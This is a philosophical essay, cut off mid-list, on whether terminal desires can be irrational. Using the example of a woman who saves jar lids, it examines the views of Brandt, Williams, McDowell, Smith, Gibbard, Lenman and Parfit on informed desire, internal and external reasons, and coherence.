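The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a test that a leftover desire might fail even in someone who has no false beliefs. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he called a desire irrational if it would not survive "cognitive psychotherapy", and rational otherwise. Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that this means repeatedly bringing the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. Brandt took the idea from real therapies but kept only their use of facts and logic. He excluded rewards, evaluative language, the therapist's prestige and even relaxation exercises, since any of these might bring in somebody else's values.

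Brandt's test goes further than Hume's because people can know a fact without dwelling on it. The lid-saver knows that the factory has closed, but she may never have held a lid and thought hard about the fact that nobody will pay for it. If doing this every day for a month would end her desire, Brandt would call the desire already irrational.

Brandt had a theory of learning to explain why this might work. According to Adrian Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, he thought that we acquire many desires by conditioning and can lose them in three ways. We can come to associate the thing we desire with something unpleasant, keep meeting it without the pleasant thing that used to accompany it, or remind ourselves how it differs from things that resemble it. The last method matters most for his argument. The lid-saver could remind herself that what she used to enjoy was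 the money, and that a lid isn't money.

Brandt named four kinds of mistaken desire, which Piper illustrates.

- Some rest on false beliefs. A man wants to be a stockbroker because he thinks his parents want him to be financially secure, but they care more about whether he is happy.
- Some come from advertising or culture and not from experience, such as a dislike of a low-prestige job that is satisfying in practice.
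- Some generalize from an untypical example. Someone whom a dog once bit wants to avoid all dogs.
- Some come from severe deprivation early in life, as when a poor childhood produces a drive to accumulate wealth.

The lid-saver's desire doesn't fit neatly under any of these, because it came from years of experience with lids that really did bring in money. Another of Piper's examples comes closer to fitting. Someone who as a baby associated condensed milk with being looked after might, as an adult, crave it to the exclusion of friendship. Piper takes Brandt to regard this craving as irrational because the person mistakes an accidental connection for a necessary one.

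But if an accidental connection is enough to make a desire irrational, almost every learned desire is irrational. The small child who came to want its mother because she brought dry clothes and food could also be reminded that she is distinct from those comforts. Brandt saw this problem and did not want to condemn affection for one's mother, or a liking for Christmas carols, just because it could conceivably fade if one kept dwelling on such differences. He therefore counted a desire as irrational only to the extent that repeated reflection would actually diminish it.

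Piper replies that this is no distinction, because what "would actually" happen under imagined conditions is still only something we conceive. That seems wrong, since we can conceive of a steel cup shattering when it hits the floor, but it wouldn't. Piper argues more convincingly that if Brandt instead waits to see which desires fade, he can't say in advance which desires are rational, and he needs to do so when he defends benevolence.

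### Whether surviving the facts makes a desire rational

A more serious objection is that Brandt's test measures only the causal effect of exposure to the facts, so the more stubborn a desire is, the more likely it is to pass. Sennett describes an alcoholic who has lost his family, his job and his friends and still can't control his drinking. If vivid reminders of all this don't weaken his desire to drink, it is rational by Brandt's definition. Brandt accepted this consequence, writing that people learn some likings so firmly at an early age that nothing will extinguish them, and that these "qualify as rational."

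Good desires can also fail the test. A student nurse who wants to help people with burns might lose the desire after vividly picturing their wounds every day for a month. We would hardly conclude that the desire had been irrational.

Piper traces the difficulty to a choice that also arises in interpreting Mill, who held that the higher pleasures are the ones that well-informed judges prefer. Their preference may be what makes a pleasure higher, or their experience may let them recognize that it is. Similarly, a desire might be rational because it survives exposure to the facts, or it might survive because the person can see that it is rational. Brandt chose the first option, which keeps value judgments out of his test but leaves him unable to say that anyone has failed to respond to the facts as they should. In Piper's example, if reading about liver damage has no effect on a drinker's desire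 for oblivion, the damage is irrelevant by Brandt's criterion to whether that desire is rational.

Sennett suggests that Brandt could have used three categories. Desires that weaken on exposure to the facts would be irrational, desires that exposure creates or strengthens would be rational, and desires that it doesn't affect would be neither. This is an improvement, because the alcoholic's craving would no longer count as rational. If exposure didn't affect the lid-saver's desire, it would be neither rational nor irrational, which is what Hume thought about passions in general. But the student nurse's desire would still count as irrational.

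Piper doubts that reflecting on a poor childhood would remove a desire for wealth, since people may take pride in how far they have come and want wealth all the more. Even if reflecting on the desire's origin did remove it, that wouldn't show that the desire had been a mistake. Schechter, in *Etiological Debunking Beyond Belief*, gives a parallel example about belief. Hunger sends him to the fridge, where he sees that the bulb has burned out. There is nothing wrong with his belief about the bulb, even though the hunger that led to it has no connection with the bulb's state.

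According to Schechter, learning how we came to have a mental state makes it less rational to keep that state if what we learn gives us reason to think there is no good explanation of how we came to have a fitting one. "Fitting" means roughly "correct", so a belief is fitting if it is true. Suppose you got all your beliefs about Jupiter's moon Europa from an eminent scientist, and then discover that the scientist enjoys misleading people. It is now less rational to keep those beliefs, because you no longer have a good explanation of how they could have come to be true.

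What this implies for terminal desires depends on what makes them fitting. Schechter expects Humeans to say that no terminal desire is fitting, or that every one is. On either view, the lid-saver could learn everything about how she came to want lids without her desire becoming less rational, just as learning the cause of a headache doesn't make the headache irrational. Schechter is inclined to disagree. He finds it irrational to devote great effort, for its own sake, to building the fourth-largest ball of twine on the East Coast and keeping it in fourth place. He also thinks a terminal desire to dance like a chicken becomes less rational to keep once the person learns that a hypnotist at a party implanted it.

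Schechter tentatively suggests that a terminal desire is fitting only if it is authentically the person's own or the person ratifies it, and perhaps only if satisfying it would not be very bad for them. The lid-saver does well by this standard. Nobody planted her desire, which grew out of years of her own work, and she may be content with it. We would need a stricter standard to find fault with it, such as one requiring that the lids be worth wanting. By that standard, the story of the factory might be evidence that her desire is flawed, but the flaw itself would be that the lids are not worth wanting.

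David Enoch has argued that Humeans have no good reason to prefer informed desires to the ones people actually have. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) reports his analogy with a watch. Putting a fresh battery in a watch makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, a fresh battery would not make the reading any more correct. Similarly, if our desires determine what is good for us, it is unclear why we should improve them first, unless we are implicitly assuming that some things are good independently of our desires.

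Sobel answers that information gives people a more accurate idea of what they are choosing. Someone who clears her palate between ice creams wants to find out which flavour she likes, and the taste of toothpaste would get in the way. She needn't think that one flavour is best regardless of what anyone likes. Sobel is writing about well-being but believes the same reply works for reasons for action.

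This is a good defence of giving people vivid information, but it justifies less than Brandt wanted. It supports making the facts vivid until a person understands what she is choosing, but not repeating them until her desire wears away. If someone eats vanilla ice cream every day for a month and gets sick of it, that doesn't show she never liked it. The lid-saver has handled thousands of lids and knows exactly what it would be like to have one more. On Sobel's rationale, her desire already counts as informed, even if a month of daily reminders would get rid of it.

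## Internal and external reasons

Besides considering the facts, however vividly presented, people decide what to do by working out what an aim involves, noticing that two aims conflict, and asking which matters more to them. Bernard Williams (1979), in *Internal and External Reasons*, based a theory of reasons on this broader kind of deliberation. On his view, people have a reason to do something only if deliberating well from their existing motives could move them to do it. He thought such deliberation can change people's ends as well as their means, so it might change the lid-saver's desire even though she has all the facts.

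### Motives and the sound deliberative route

Williams begins with a model on which people have a reason to do whatever would satisfy one of their desires. He calls it "sub-Humean" because he thinks Hume's own view was more complex. To show what is wrong with the model, he describes a man who wants a gin and tonic and has a bottle of petrol that he believes is gin. If the man mixes the petrol with tonic and drinks it, we can explain what he does just as we would if it were gin. Yet it would be very odd to say that he has a reason to drink it, rather than that he only thinks he has one.

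Williams concludes that a desire gives someone no reason to do something if the desire depends on a false belief, or if the person is wrong in thinking that the act would satisfy it. In his example, a man who wants gin mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. His desire to drink what is in the bottle depends on that false belief, so it gives him no reason to drink it. His desire for gin doesn't depend on a mistake, but it gives him no reason to drink the petrol either, because petrol won't satisfy it. People can also have reasons they don't know about. If there is gin in the cupboard beside him, the man has a reason to open the cupboard, even if he doesn't know the gin is there.

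Williams further broadens the model by replacing desires with the agent's "subjective motivational set", which also includes loyalties, projects, emotional reactions and dispositions to evaluate things in certain ways. None of these has to be selfish. He also replaces the search for means with deliberation in general. According to *Internal Reasons and the Obscurity of Blame* (1989), someone has a reason to do something if they could conclude that they should do it "by a sound deliberative route" from the motives they actually have. A route is sound, roughly, if the person starts from no false beliefs, reasons validly and makes full use of imagination.

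Reasons of this kind are internal reasons. An external reason would be one that a person had whatever their motives, and Williams thinks there are none. Suppose someone needs medicine but says he has no interest in his health. We would normally say he has a reason to take it, because we assume that at some level he wants to be well, and we may well be right. But if his lack of interest doesn't rest on a false belief and would survive deliberation, Williams accepts that he has no reason to take the medicine. The man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays may be in the same position. Parfit thinks results like this refute the theory. As *Beyond Objectivism and Subjectivism* explains, he holds that everyone has a reason to avoid their own future agony.

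### What deliberation can do to an end

The simplest thing deliberation can do is correct a false belief, but the lid-saver has none to correct.

Deliberation can also use imagination. Williams observes that people sometimes want a thing only because they haven't pictured in enough detail what it would involve. The lid-saver knows what it is like to have one more lid, but she may never have pictured the collection filling her spare room and then the hall, or a nephew taking it all to the dump after she dies. If picturing this would end her desire, on Williams's view she only thinks she has a reason to save more lids. Unlike Brandt, Williams doesn't ask her to repeat the exercise. Picturing the collection's future might also leave her desire unchanged or strengthen it, because imagination can create desires as well as end them.

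Deliberation can also make an end more specific. Someone who wants an entertaining evening has to decide what would be entertaining. This kind of thinking might well stop a woman who saved lids out of thrift, since she could realize that renting a garage for them isn't thrifty. But the lid-saver doesn't want lids as a form of anything else. She can ask what would make her collection a good one, and perhaps settle on one lid of every size. She might then save far fewer lids, but she would still want them for their own sake.

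Deliberation can also reveal a conflict between ends. Perhaps the lids fill the only room where the woman's sister could stay. The woman can look for a way to keep the lids and host her sister, such as by moving the lids out each summer, and if there isn't one she can ask which she cares about more. If she cares more about her sister, she has most reason to clear the room. On Williams's view she still has some reason to keep the lids, since people often have reasons to do things that they have stronger reasons not to do. Like Hubin's Amelia, she may even have a reason to get rid of the desire.

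Deliberation may be more likely to change the desire itself when it draws on her dispositions to evaluate things. Suppose she has always thought her brother foolish for hoarding string. If she came to see her lid collecting the same way, she might stop caring about lids, and the criticism would have come from her own standards. But if she has no such attitudes, has pictured the whole future of the collection, and wants nothing that competes with it, then no sound deliberative route leads her to give up lids. The desire's origin doesn't count against it either, unless she cares where her desires come from.

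In many cases there may be no fact about whether she could reason her way out of the desire. Williams holds that there is no fixed boundary between practical reasoning and inspiration or conversion. He thinks a theory of practical reasoning should preserve this vagueness, but as a result his own theory won't always determine whether someone has a reason.

### The argument against external reasons

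Owen Wingrave, the hero of a Henry James story, comes from a family in which all the men have been soldiers, and his relatives insist that he join the army too. Owen hates everything about military life, and nothing he cares about would lead him, through deliberation, to enlist. If his relatives would still say, knowing all this, that there is a reason for him to enlist, they must mean an external reason. Williams argues, roughly as follows, that no claim about external reasons is true.

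1. If a consideration is a reason for someone to act, that person could act for that reason, and it would then help to explain the action.
2. Nothing explains an intentional action except something that motivates the person.
3. An external reason would exist whatever the person's motives, so its existence alone could never explain what anyone does. The person would have to come to believe in it, and gain a new motive by doing so.
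4. To show that the reason was there all along, the person must arrive at the belief and the motive by deliberating correctly.
5. People can deliberate only from motives they already have. If Owen could reach the new motive from those, his reason would be internal. If he couldn't, he can't reach it by deliberating correctly.
6. Therefore there are no external reasons.

Williams grants that believing one has a reason can motivate. If Owen came to believe that his family's tradition of military honour was a reason to enlist, he would be someone moved by family honour, and he might then have an internal reason. The argument therefore depends on how he could come to believe it. The fourth step excludes routes that wouldn't show he had been overlooking a reason, such as being won over by a stirring speech from his relatives.

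One might reply that rational people have a standing desire to do whatever they have reason to do, and that Owen could deliberate from this desire. Williams thinks this does not solve the problem, because the desire would not affect Owen's choice until he believed he had a reason to enlist, and nobody has yet explained what would make that belief true.

Finlay's *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons* (2009) lists the flaws that critics have found in the argument as philosophers usually read it. Many of them concern the word "could" in the first premise. If "could" means that an ideally rational Owen would be moved, most philosophers will accept the premise, but the argument is then open to Korsgaard's objection, since Owen may be less than ideally rational because he lacks some motive. If it means that Owen would be moved after deliberating from his present motives, the premise already assumes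 that all reasons are internal.

Finlay reads Williams differently, as starting from a claim about meaning. To call family tradition a reason for Owen to enlist is to say that it would explain why he was moved to enlist if he deliberated soundly. Nothing could explain that independently of Owen's own motives and dispositions, so claims about external reasons are false. This argument is better, but it depends on the claim about meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a plausible rival, that a reason to enlist explains why enlisting would be good, whether or not anyone would be moved to do it.

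The first premise also faces apparent counterexamples. Schroeder imagines Nate, who loves successful surprise parties. A party waiting for him at home is a reason for him to go home, but he can't go home for that reason, because learning about the party would spoil it. In *Reasons and Practical Possibility*, Robertson defends the premise and points out that many externalists also accept it. If they are right, their dispute with internalists is mainly about whether people can recognize a reason only by deliberating from motives they already have.

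### The man who treats his wife badly

In his paper on blame, Williams imagines telling a man that he has a reason to be nicer to his wife. When the man asks what the reason is, Williams answers that she is his wife, and the man says he doesn't care. If this is true, and no sound deliberation would make him care, Williams holds that the man has no reason to treat her better. We can still call him cruel, selfish and ungrateful, and say that things would be much better if he changed. But Williams thinks we are bluffing if we also call him irrational.

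T. M. Scanlon, an American moral philosopher, replied in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that these criticisms presuppose the reason that Williams denies. To call the man inconsiderate is to say that his indifference to his wife's distress is a defect. It is hard to see why it would be one if her distress gives him no reason to act differently, since nobody thinks his indifference to jar lids is a defect. Scanlon can say that the man fails to see a reason he has without calling him irrational. Williams later conceded that his opponents could drop the charge of irrationality.

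Williams did not concede the rest. He answered that the man certainly has a fault, but that the fault is that these considerations are not reasons for him. This is consistent, though internalists then have to explain why it is a fault to lack concern for one's wife but not for lids. They can point to the harm the man does and to how much other people care about it. That explains why we condemn him, but it doesn't capture Scanlon's thought that the man himself is missing something.

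Parfit (1997), in *Reasons and Motivation*, goes further than Scanlon and holds that all reasons are external. Suppose the hotel guest who thinks the building is on fire hasn't noticed that the canal below is frozen. The ice is a reason not to jump, although it can't motivate him until he knows about it. Williams would agree, because the guest presumably wants to live and would stay where he is if he knew about the ice. But Parfit thinks that knowing the facts doesn't guarantee a response to the reasons they provide, so the husband may know all about his wife's misery and still fail to respond to the reason it gives him.

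Reasons for belief offer a parallel. A man may refuse to believe that his wife is having an affair despite all the evidence, but his wishes don't weaken that evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, internalists can reply that belief aims at truth whereas action aims at satisfying some desire, so only reasons for belief are independent of what people want. But Parfit would hardly accept this account of the aim of action, since he thinks people act well when they pursue what is worth achieving.

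Williams also complains that he can't tell what claims about external reasons mean. Owen's relatives surely don't mean that rational deliberation would lead him to enlist. Parfit would say they mean that some fact counts in favour of enlisting, a notion he thinks we can't explain in other terms, any more than we can explain necessity or time. Readers who find this notion clear won't be troubled by Williams's complaint, but the notion won't help much in an argument with the lid-saver. If she insists that something counts in favour of saving another lid, Parfit has no definition to correct her with and will have to persuade her by comparing examples.

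### Coming to see a reason without reasoning one's way to it

In *Might There Be External Reasons?* (1995), John McDowell rejects the fourth step of Williams's argument. He agrees that people who come to recognize an external reason must come to see things correctly, but denies that they must do so by deliberating correctly. They might do so through a good upbringing, or later through something more like a conversion. For example, a man who has always found chamber music tedious might come to love it after sharing a house with a cellist. No argument from his earlier motives changed his mind, but he may be right that the music was worth hearing all along. McDowell thinks a decent upbringing can similarly enable people to see ethical reasons that nobody could have argued them into seeing.

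According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millgram makes the related suggestion that new experiences, such as unexpected pleasures, can reveal reasons with no basis in a person's earlier desires. An internalist can accept many of these cases, because most people already want to enjoy themselves and have simply found a new way to do so. McDowell's cases are harder to explain this way, since the converted person may come to care about something quite new.

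But people can be converted to anything. Owen's relatives might convert him to military honour, and a year in the lid-saver's house might convert a lonely lodger to saving lids. Both would feel they now saw what they had been missing. Williams required correct deliberation to distinguish recognizing a reason from merely changing one's motives, and McDowell needs another way to do this. He can say that a conversion is an improvement when the person ends up seeing reasons that really exist. That answer is coherent, and it is enough to resist Williams's claim that external reasons are impossible. But we would need to know which reasons exist before we could tell good conversions from bad ones, so the fact that people undergo conversions is not evidence for external reasons.

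### Recent defences of internalism

Critics of internalism often say that it misdescribes moral thinking. Someone who stops to help an injured stranger is thinking about the stranger, not about their own motives. Queloz (2024) replies in *Internalism from the ethnographic stance* that internalism explains what makes something a reason for a person, not how that person should deliberate. Just as we need eyes to see but don't see our own eyes, the helper needs some disposition to care about strangers but doesn't have to reason from the premise that they have it.

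Williams explained how blame might be appropriate even when the person had no internal reason to act differently. If the husband wants other people's respect, blaming him may give him a new reason to treat his wife better. Many philosophers find this unsatisfying because they think blame is appropriate only if he deserves it, whether or not it works. Julia Markovits defends a version of internalism on which such a man would have moral reasons anyway, because fully rational deliberation would lead him to them.

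Kate Manne accepts that a husband who mistreats his wife may have no reason to be kinder to her, and bases her argument on what it is to reason with someone. She borrows P. F. Strawson's distinction between engaging with people and treating them as problems to manage. On her view, reasons are considerations that an ideal adviser could properly offer while engaging with someone. If an adviser has talked everything through with the husband and knows that he still won't want to be kinder, continuing to press him is no longer reasoning with him. So he has no reason to be kinder, though other people may have every reason to protect his wife.

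*Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy* (2015) offers two counterexamples to Manne's theory and rejects her attempt to base reasons on a practice of giving advice. Theories that define people's reasons by what they would want in better circumstances risk committing the conditional fallacy, because the better circumstances may remove the reason. For example, the man with the petrol has a reason to find out what is in his bottle, but once an adviser has told him, he no longer has any motive to find out. Manne suggests dividing the conversation into stages. The adviser could first ask whether he would like to know what is in the bottle, and he would say yes. This handles the petrol case, but it is still doubtful whether rules for good advice determine what reasons people have. Brunero, in *Recent Work on Internal and External Reasons*, examines several newer arguments for internalism,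 including arguments from the practice of reasoning with others, and concludes that none gives sufficient reason to accept it.

Manne thinks that the lack of any suitable motive rules out a reason, but departs from the usual Humean view in doubting that having a motive is enough to create one. Williams presented his formula as at least a necessary condition for having a reason. He thought it was probably sufficient too, but hardly argued for this. The lid-saver has the motive, so if a motive that survives sound deliberation is sufficient, she has a reason to save another lid. If it is only necessary, an internalist can agree with Parfit that nothing counts in favour of saving one, but must add that the lid-saver has no reason to stop unless something else she cares about would lead her to.

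## Whether coherence can rule out a terminal desire

The lid-saver passes Williams's test because nothing else she cares about would lead her to stop saving lids. Michael Smith thought Williams had left out an important part of deliberation, which is checking whether our desires make sense together. If he was right, we might be able to criticize a terminal desire for not fitting with a person's other desires, without calling its object bad. Critics of his proposal object that we can find a conflict between desires without knowing which one to give up.

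### Preferences that go round in a circle

The least controversial requirement of coherence is that preferences should not form a cycle. Suppose the woman prefers tin lids to zinc, brass to tin, and zinc to brass. She has a zinc lid, and she pays a dealer a penny to swap it for a tin one. She then pays a second penny to swap the tin lid for a brass one, and a third to swap the brass lid for the original zinc one. She now has the lid she started with and is three pence poorer, although she preferred making each swap to refusing it.

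Something is wrong with this set of preferences, but the fault can't be traced to any one of them, since reversing any of the three would break the cycle. The requirement also excludes very little. If she compares three things and is never indifferent, her preferences can form eight patterns. Two are cycles, and the other six are all the possible rankings of three things. So a ban on cycles doesn't exclude any ranking, including that of Hume's man who would rather see the world destroyed than have his finger scratched. Reversing a ranking never creates a cycle, so if a saint passes the test, so does someone who ranks everything in the opposite order. The same is true of the standard axioms of decision theory, which also cover preferences between gambles.

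Even someone with cyclic preferences may be able to defend them as coherent. The woman could say that a zinc lid obtained by giving up brass is a different thing from the zinc lid she began with, so she never ranked the same things in a circle. The British philosopher John Broome pointed out that to reject this defense, we have to say that some differences don't justify a preference, which is already a claim about what it is rational to want.

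Desires can also be coherent even when they can't all be satisfied. Hills (2008), in *Why Prefer a System of Desires?*, imagines a man with five dollars who wants to give five dollars to each of two charities. If he had two beliefs that couldn't both be true, he would have to give one up. But we wouldn't think him more rational if he stopped caring about the second charity. Similarly, the woman may want both to keep her lids and to have her sister to stay without being incoherent.

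It would be incoherent for her to want lids for their own sake while believing them undesirable, given the idea, which Smith borrows from Judith Jarvis Thomson in *Parfit's Mistaken Metaethics*, that a desire is correct if its object is desirable. But she could restore coherence by changing either the desire or the belief, and if she has no opinion about whether lids are desirable, there is no incoherence to remove.

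### Smith's stronger standard

Smith proposed a more demanding kind of coherence in *The Moral Problem* (1994) and "Internal Reasons" (1995). He modeled it on reflective equilibrium, a method John Rawls described for moral beliefs. We begin with judgments about particular cases, look for principles that would explain them, and revise the judgments or the principles until they fit together. Smith thought we could treat terminal desires the same way, by asking whether a more general desire would justify the specific ones we have.

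*Converging on values* (Hubin 1999) gives an example of how this might work. Two people want their friends to flourish but don't have the same desire for strangers. They look for a difference between friends and strangers that they are willing to call relevant, and can't find one, so they come to want everyone to flourish. They have acquired a new terminal desire by reasoning, without needing the premise that indifference to strangers is bad. Smith expected such changes to be widespread. In a passage that Overton (1996) quotes, he writes that "systematic reasoning creates new underived desires and destroys old", where "underived" means terminal.

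Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, restates the standard he then held. A terminal desire escapes rational criticism only if it meets three conditions:

1. It is suitably general.
2. It belongs to a set of desires that is as coherent and unified as possible.
3. Everyone whose desires and beliefs escaped criticism would converge on it.

Smith added convergence because people can have very different sets of desires that are each general and unified. Without it, a desire might survive just because of where the person started. Smith considered such a desire arbitrary because another equally rational agent could lack it, not because of its origin or a distinction within it. The convergence has to include every possible rational agent, because even if everyone alive wanted only pleasure, their agreement would still be an accident.

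Smith avoided the absurd requirement that every rational agent prefer beer to wine by treating such a preference as part of a person's circumstances. Beer drinkers and wine drinkers can agree that anyone who prefers wine has a reason to visit a good wine bar. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, explains the idea with the philosopher Allan Gibbard's distinction between tastes and ideals. Gibbard's dislike of spinach is a taste, because he is willing to eat it if he comes to like it. His opposition to cruelty is an ideal, because he wants not to be cruel even if he comes to want to be. For their desires to converge in Smith's sense, rational agents would have to agree about which preferences are tastes and share all the same ideals, including personal ones such as dressing well.

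The lid-saver may therefore escape criticism quite easily. If she wouldn't mind losing interest in lids one day, her desire resembles a taste, and every rational agent could agree that someone with that taste may as well save lids. Her desire is harder to defend if she thinks she should go on saving lids even if she stopped caring about them. It is then an ideal, and by Smith's standard every possible rational agent must agree with it.

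### Deleting the lids or finding a principle for them

Suppose her desire about the lids isn't a mere taste. She also wants her sister to be happy, her friends to do well, and herself to stay healthy. She could bring these other desires under a general desire that people should live well, but the desire about the lids doesn't fit under it. Hills reports that Smith expected us to be inclined to give up an ad hoc desire that we can't fit into any system.

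The woman could instead look for a principle that applies to lids. She might come to want well-made things not to go to waste, and start saving corks and biscuit tins too. Her desire for lids would then have the kind of support that Smith recommends, and she would be saving more things than before.

Deletion would leave her with one basic desire instead of two, but so would combining them into a desire that nothing of use be lost, whether it is a friend's talent or a lid. And if having fewer basic desires is always better, she could keep her desire for the lids and stop caring about people, since someone who wants only one thing has perfectly unified desires. Smith could avoid this result by saying that she should change as little as possible and give priority to what she wants most, but then she could keep her desire for the lids if it were strong enough.

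Hubin calls one set of desires an "admissible successor" to another if a person could get from the old set to the new one by correcting their beliefs and deliberating as Smith describes, without making a rational error. He thinks it almost certain that some sets have more than one admissible successor, just as many theories can fit the same observations. The lid-saver's desires are plausibly one such set, since giving up lid-saving and adopting a principle against waste both seem permissible. If so, there is no fact about what she would want if she were fully rational, unless quirks of her psychology settle it.

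It is also unclear why she has to unify her desires. Hubin imagines wanting to eat strawberries, raspberries and oranges, but not blackberries or tangerines. It would be tidier to want all the berries and none of the citrus fruit, but it is hard to see what mistake the change would correct. We can at least hope that a unified theory is more likely to be true when we are dealing with beliefs, but Humeans can't say the same of terminal desires. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks why people who doubt there is any objective ethical truth shouldn't stop systematizing their values once it becomes uncomfortable. They might answer that they care about being consistent, but that is another desire, which the lid-saver may not share.

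In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit criticized Smith's appeal to unity. His example of squeaking chalk shows part of the difficulty. People's dislike of the sound is neither general nor connected with anything else they want, but it doesn't seem irrational. Smith replies that Parfit shows at most that some terminal desires are exempt from the pressure towards generality and unity. He thinks others are clearly subject to it, such as the desires people express when they state fundamental moral principles. This reply is reasonable, but Smith then needs a way to tell which desires are exempt. A wish to save jar lids seems more like a dislike of squeaking chalk than like a moral principle, so it may be exempt too.

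### The coherent anorexic and the coherent Caligula

A standard of coherence should also be tested on desires that almost everyone rejects. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), Gibbard imagined an ideally coherent anorexic who would rather starve to death than have a body plump enough to keep her alive. Unlike many people with anorexia, she sees her body accurately and isn't torn about what she wants. She also knows what starvation will do to her, and her preference would survive any number of Brandt's vivid reminders.

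Her desire also need not be isolated from her other values. She may value self-denial in everything and want a thin body as part of a life in which she gives in to no appetite. Starving will prevent her from satisfying many other desires, but she knows this and prefers to starve. Unity therefore gives her no reason to eat, and may give her a reason to drop whatever love of comfort she still has.

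Gibbard concluded that "irrational" can't simply mean "incoherent or ill-informed", because we can understand someone who calls her irrational while granting that she is neither. He did not conclude that it is rational for her to starve. On his theory, people who call her irrational express their acceptance of norms that forbid what she does. A Humean can accept that people talk this way and still deny that she has made a mistake in reasoning.

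Gibbard's other character, the ideally coherent Caligula, wants to maximize the suffering of other people. He makes no error of fact or logic, and he has no kinder desires that an argument could appeal to. He meets the standard of unity better than most of us, since one general aim organizes everything he does. If his exemption of himself seems arbitrary, he could remove it by wanting to suffer too.

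Unity could even make such a person worse. Suppose the imaginary Caligula wants every creature to suffer except his horse. His fondness for the horse fits badly with his other desires, as the lids did with the woman's, and the simplest way for him to unify his desires is to give up that fondness. If a bad fit counts against the lids, it also counts against his one decent desire.

Sharon Street defends even the man who is indifferent to pain on Tuesdays, as long as he is coherent. She also accepts that someone like Caligula would have reason to do terrible things. Smith did not want to accept this. Since generality and unity don't exclude Caligula's aim, he had to rely on convergence to exclude it.

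### Whether rational agents would converge

Smith was optimistic about convergence because people once deeply disagreed about moral questions that are now settled. He thought the best explanation was that argument had led them to converge on moral truths that were far from obvious. Sobel replies that many past agreements had other causes, such as religious authority, a shared upbringing, and the fact that the people with the most reason to object were in no position to do so. He thinks Smith needed examples in which good arguments alone led people with radically different starting points to agree, and didn't provide them.

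Hubin compares someone who wants others to flourish with someone who wants them to suffer and die. He sees nothing that would make their desires converge, even if we corrected all their beliefs and let them reason for as long as they liked. Reflection might even increase disagreement. Two people who differ slightly over income tax might think it through and end up as a radical egalitarian and a defender of laissez-faire.

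Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons, who also criticized the convergence requirement, devised a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth. Its inhabitants are much like us, but they feel guilt more readily and sympathy less. In the story, reflection leads them to a morality of strict duties and leads people on Earth to a morality of good consequences. The people on each planet might reason impeccably and converge with one another. If convergence within a planet is enough for there to be reasons, then what there is reason to do differs between the planets, which is the relativism Smith wanted to avoid. If the two peoples have to converge with each other, we need to know what would make them do so.

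Lenman (1999), in *Michael Smith and the Daleks*, argues that no account of rationality will do what Smith wants, which is to lead everyone to the same values. If rationality requires little more than consistency, it is very unlikely to do this. If it requires more, convergence becomes likelier, but only because we have built some morality into it. His example is the daleks, aliens from the television series *Doctor Who*. They are brilliant logicians and chess players, and they care above all about conquering territory and exterminating everyone else. We can call them malignant, but to call them irrational we would need a definition of "rational" that they have no reason to accept.

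Lenman adds that if every starting point leads to the same values, some people must end up very far from where they began, and we might be among them. He thinks that if ideal reasoning turned out to make everyone agree with the daleks, we would lose interest in ideal reasoning, not in justice. This is hard to deny, and it suggests that our confidence in our values doesn't come from a belief that all rational agents would share them.

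Lenman also rejects the thought behind the requirement, that a desire loses its authority if a rational agent could lack it. Reason doesn't require Romeo to love Juliet, and he would not love her less on learning this. Similarly, Sobel argues that if he likes chocolate ice cream more than vanilla, he has a reason to choose chocolate, whatever other rational agents want. Smith had said that unless the desires of all rational agents converged, there would be no normative reasons at all. Sobel observes that in that case nobody would have a reason even to avoid pain.

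In *The Non-arbitrariness of Reasons* (1999), Smith replied that Lenman's criticisms miss their target and that the anti-rationalism behind them is implausible. He later gave up the 1994 standard, but for a reason closer to Lenman's dilemma than to the examples of Romeo or the ice cream.

### Why Smith gave up the 1994 answer

Smith now agrees that generality and unity can't explain why all rational agents would converge, and that adding information about means and ends wouldn't help. In 1994 he had used beliefs to explain this convergence. He assumed that rational people want what they believe to be desirable, so if good arguments brought those beliefs into agreement, their terminal desires would come to agree too.

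A person who begins reflective equilibrium with bad premises may end up with a unified set of bad conclusions, so Smith had to say which premises a rational person may start from. The natural answer, that they are the premises that lead to knowledge of what is desirable, would have been circular, because he had defined the desirable as whatever ideal reasoners would converge on wanting and so couldn't use it to pick out those reasoners.

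He illustrates this with two imaginary philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, whose names play on those of the utilitarian Peter Singer and the contractualist T. M. Scanlon. Both are excellent at their work. Each carefully considers the other's premises and rejects them on grounds that satisfy him. Shinger ends up with utilitarian beliefs and desires, and Shcanlon with contractualist ones. If both are ideal reasoners, ideal reasoners don't converge. If only one is, we have to say what mistake the other made without citing his conclusion as the mistake.

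In *The Moral Problem*, Smith tried to explain what mistake people make when their desires fail to converge, without assuming which desires ideal reasoners would end up with. He suggested that such people may be guilty of group-think or intellectual arrogance, and he brought the charge of arrogance against Gilbert Harman's example of a successful criminal who sees no reason not to harm his victims. But a criminal might listen patiently to everyone and remain unmoved, and *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* argues that Smith's response is inadequate. Smith concedes that he never managed to say what arrogance or group-think is without making that assumption about ideal reasoners. He calls his attempt to vindicate intrinsically desirable states of affairs a failure.

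He still rejects Humeanism and holds that terminal desires should be suitably general and belong to a unified set. He now also argues that certain further desires are part of being an ideal agent. If that argument works, it gives him grounds for criticizing Caligula that don't depend on how well Caligula's desires fit together. The argument doesn't settle whether the lid-saver should give up her desire for lids or come to care about corks as well.

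## Indifference to pain on future Tuesdays

Parfit thought that a pattern of concern can be irrational no matter how well it fits with a person's other desires, and that one example is enough to show this. The person in the example must have no false beliefs, because a Humean would otherwise attribute the irrationality to a false belief rather than to the desire.

### The case and what it excludes

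Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a man who cares a great deal about how pleasant or painful his future will be. He cares equally about every part of it, except that he never cares about pain or pleasure on a future Tuesday. Once a Tuesday arrives, he cares about what happens to him that day as much as anyone would. Given a choice between a very painful operation next Tuesday and a much less painful one next Wednesday, he chooses the one on Tuesday.

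Parfit then rules out the beliefs that might explain this choice.

- The man is not mistaken about the pain. He knows that the operation will hurt much more on Tuesday.
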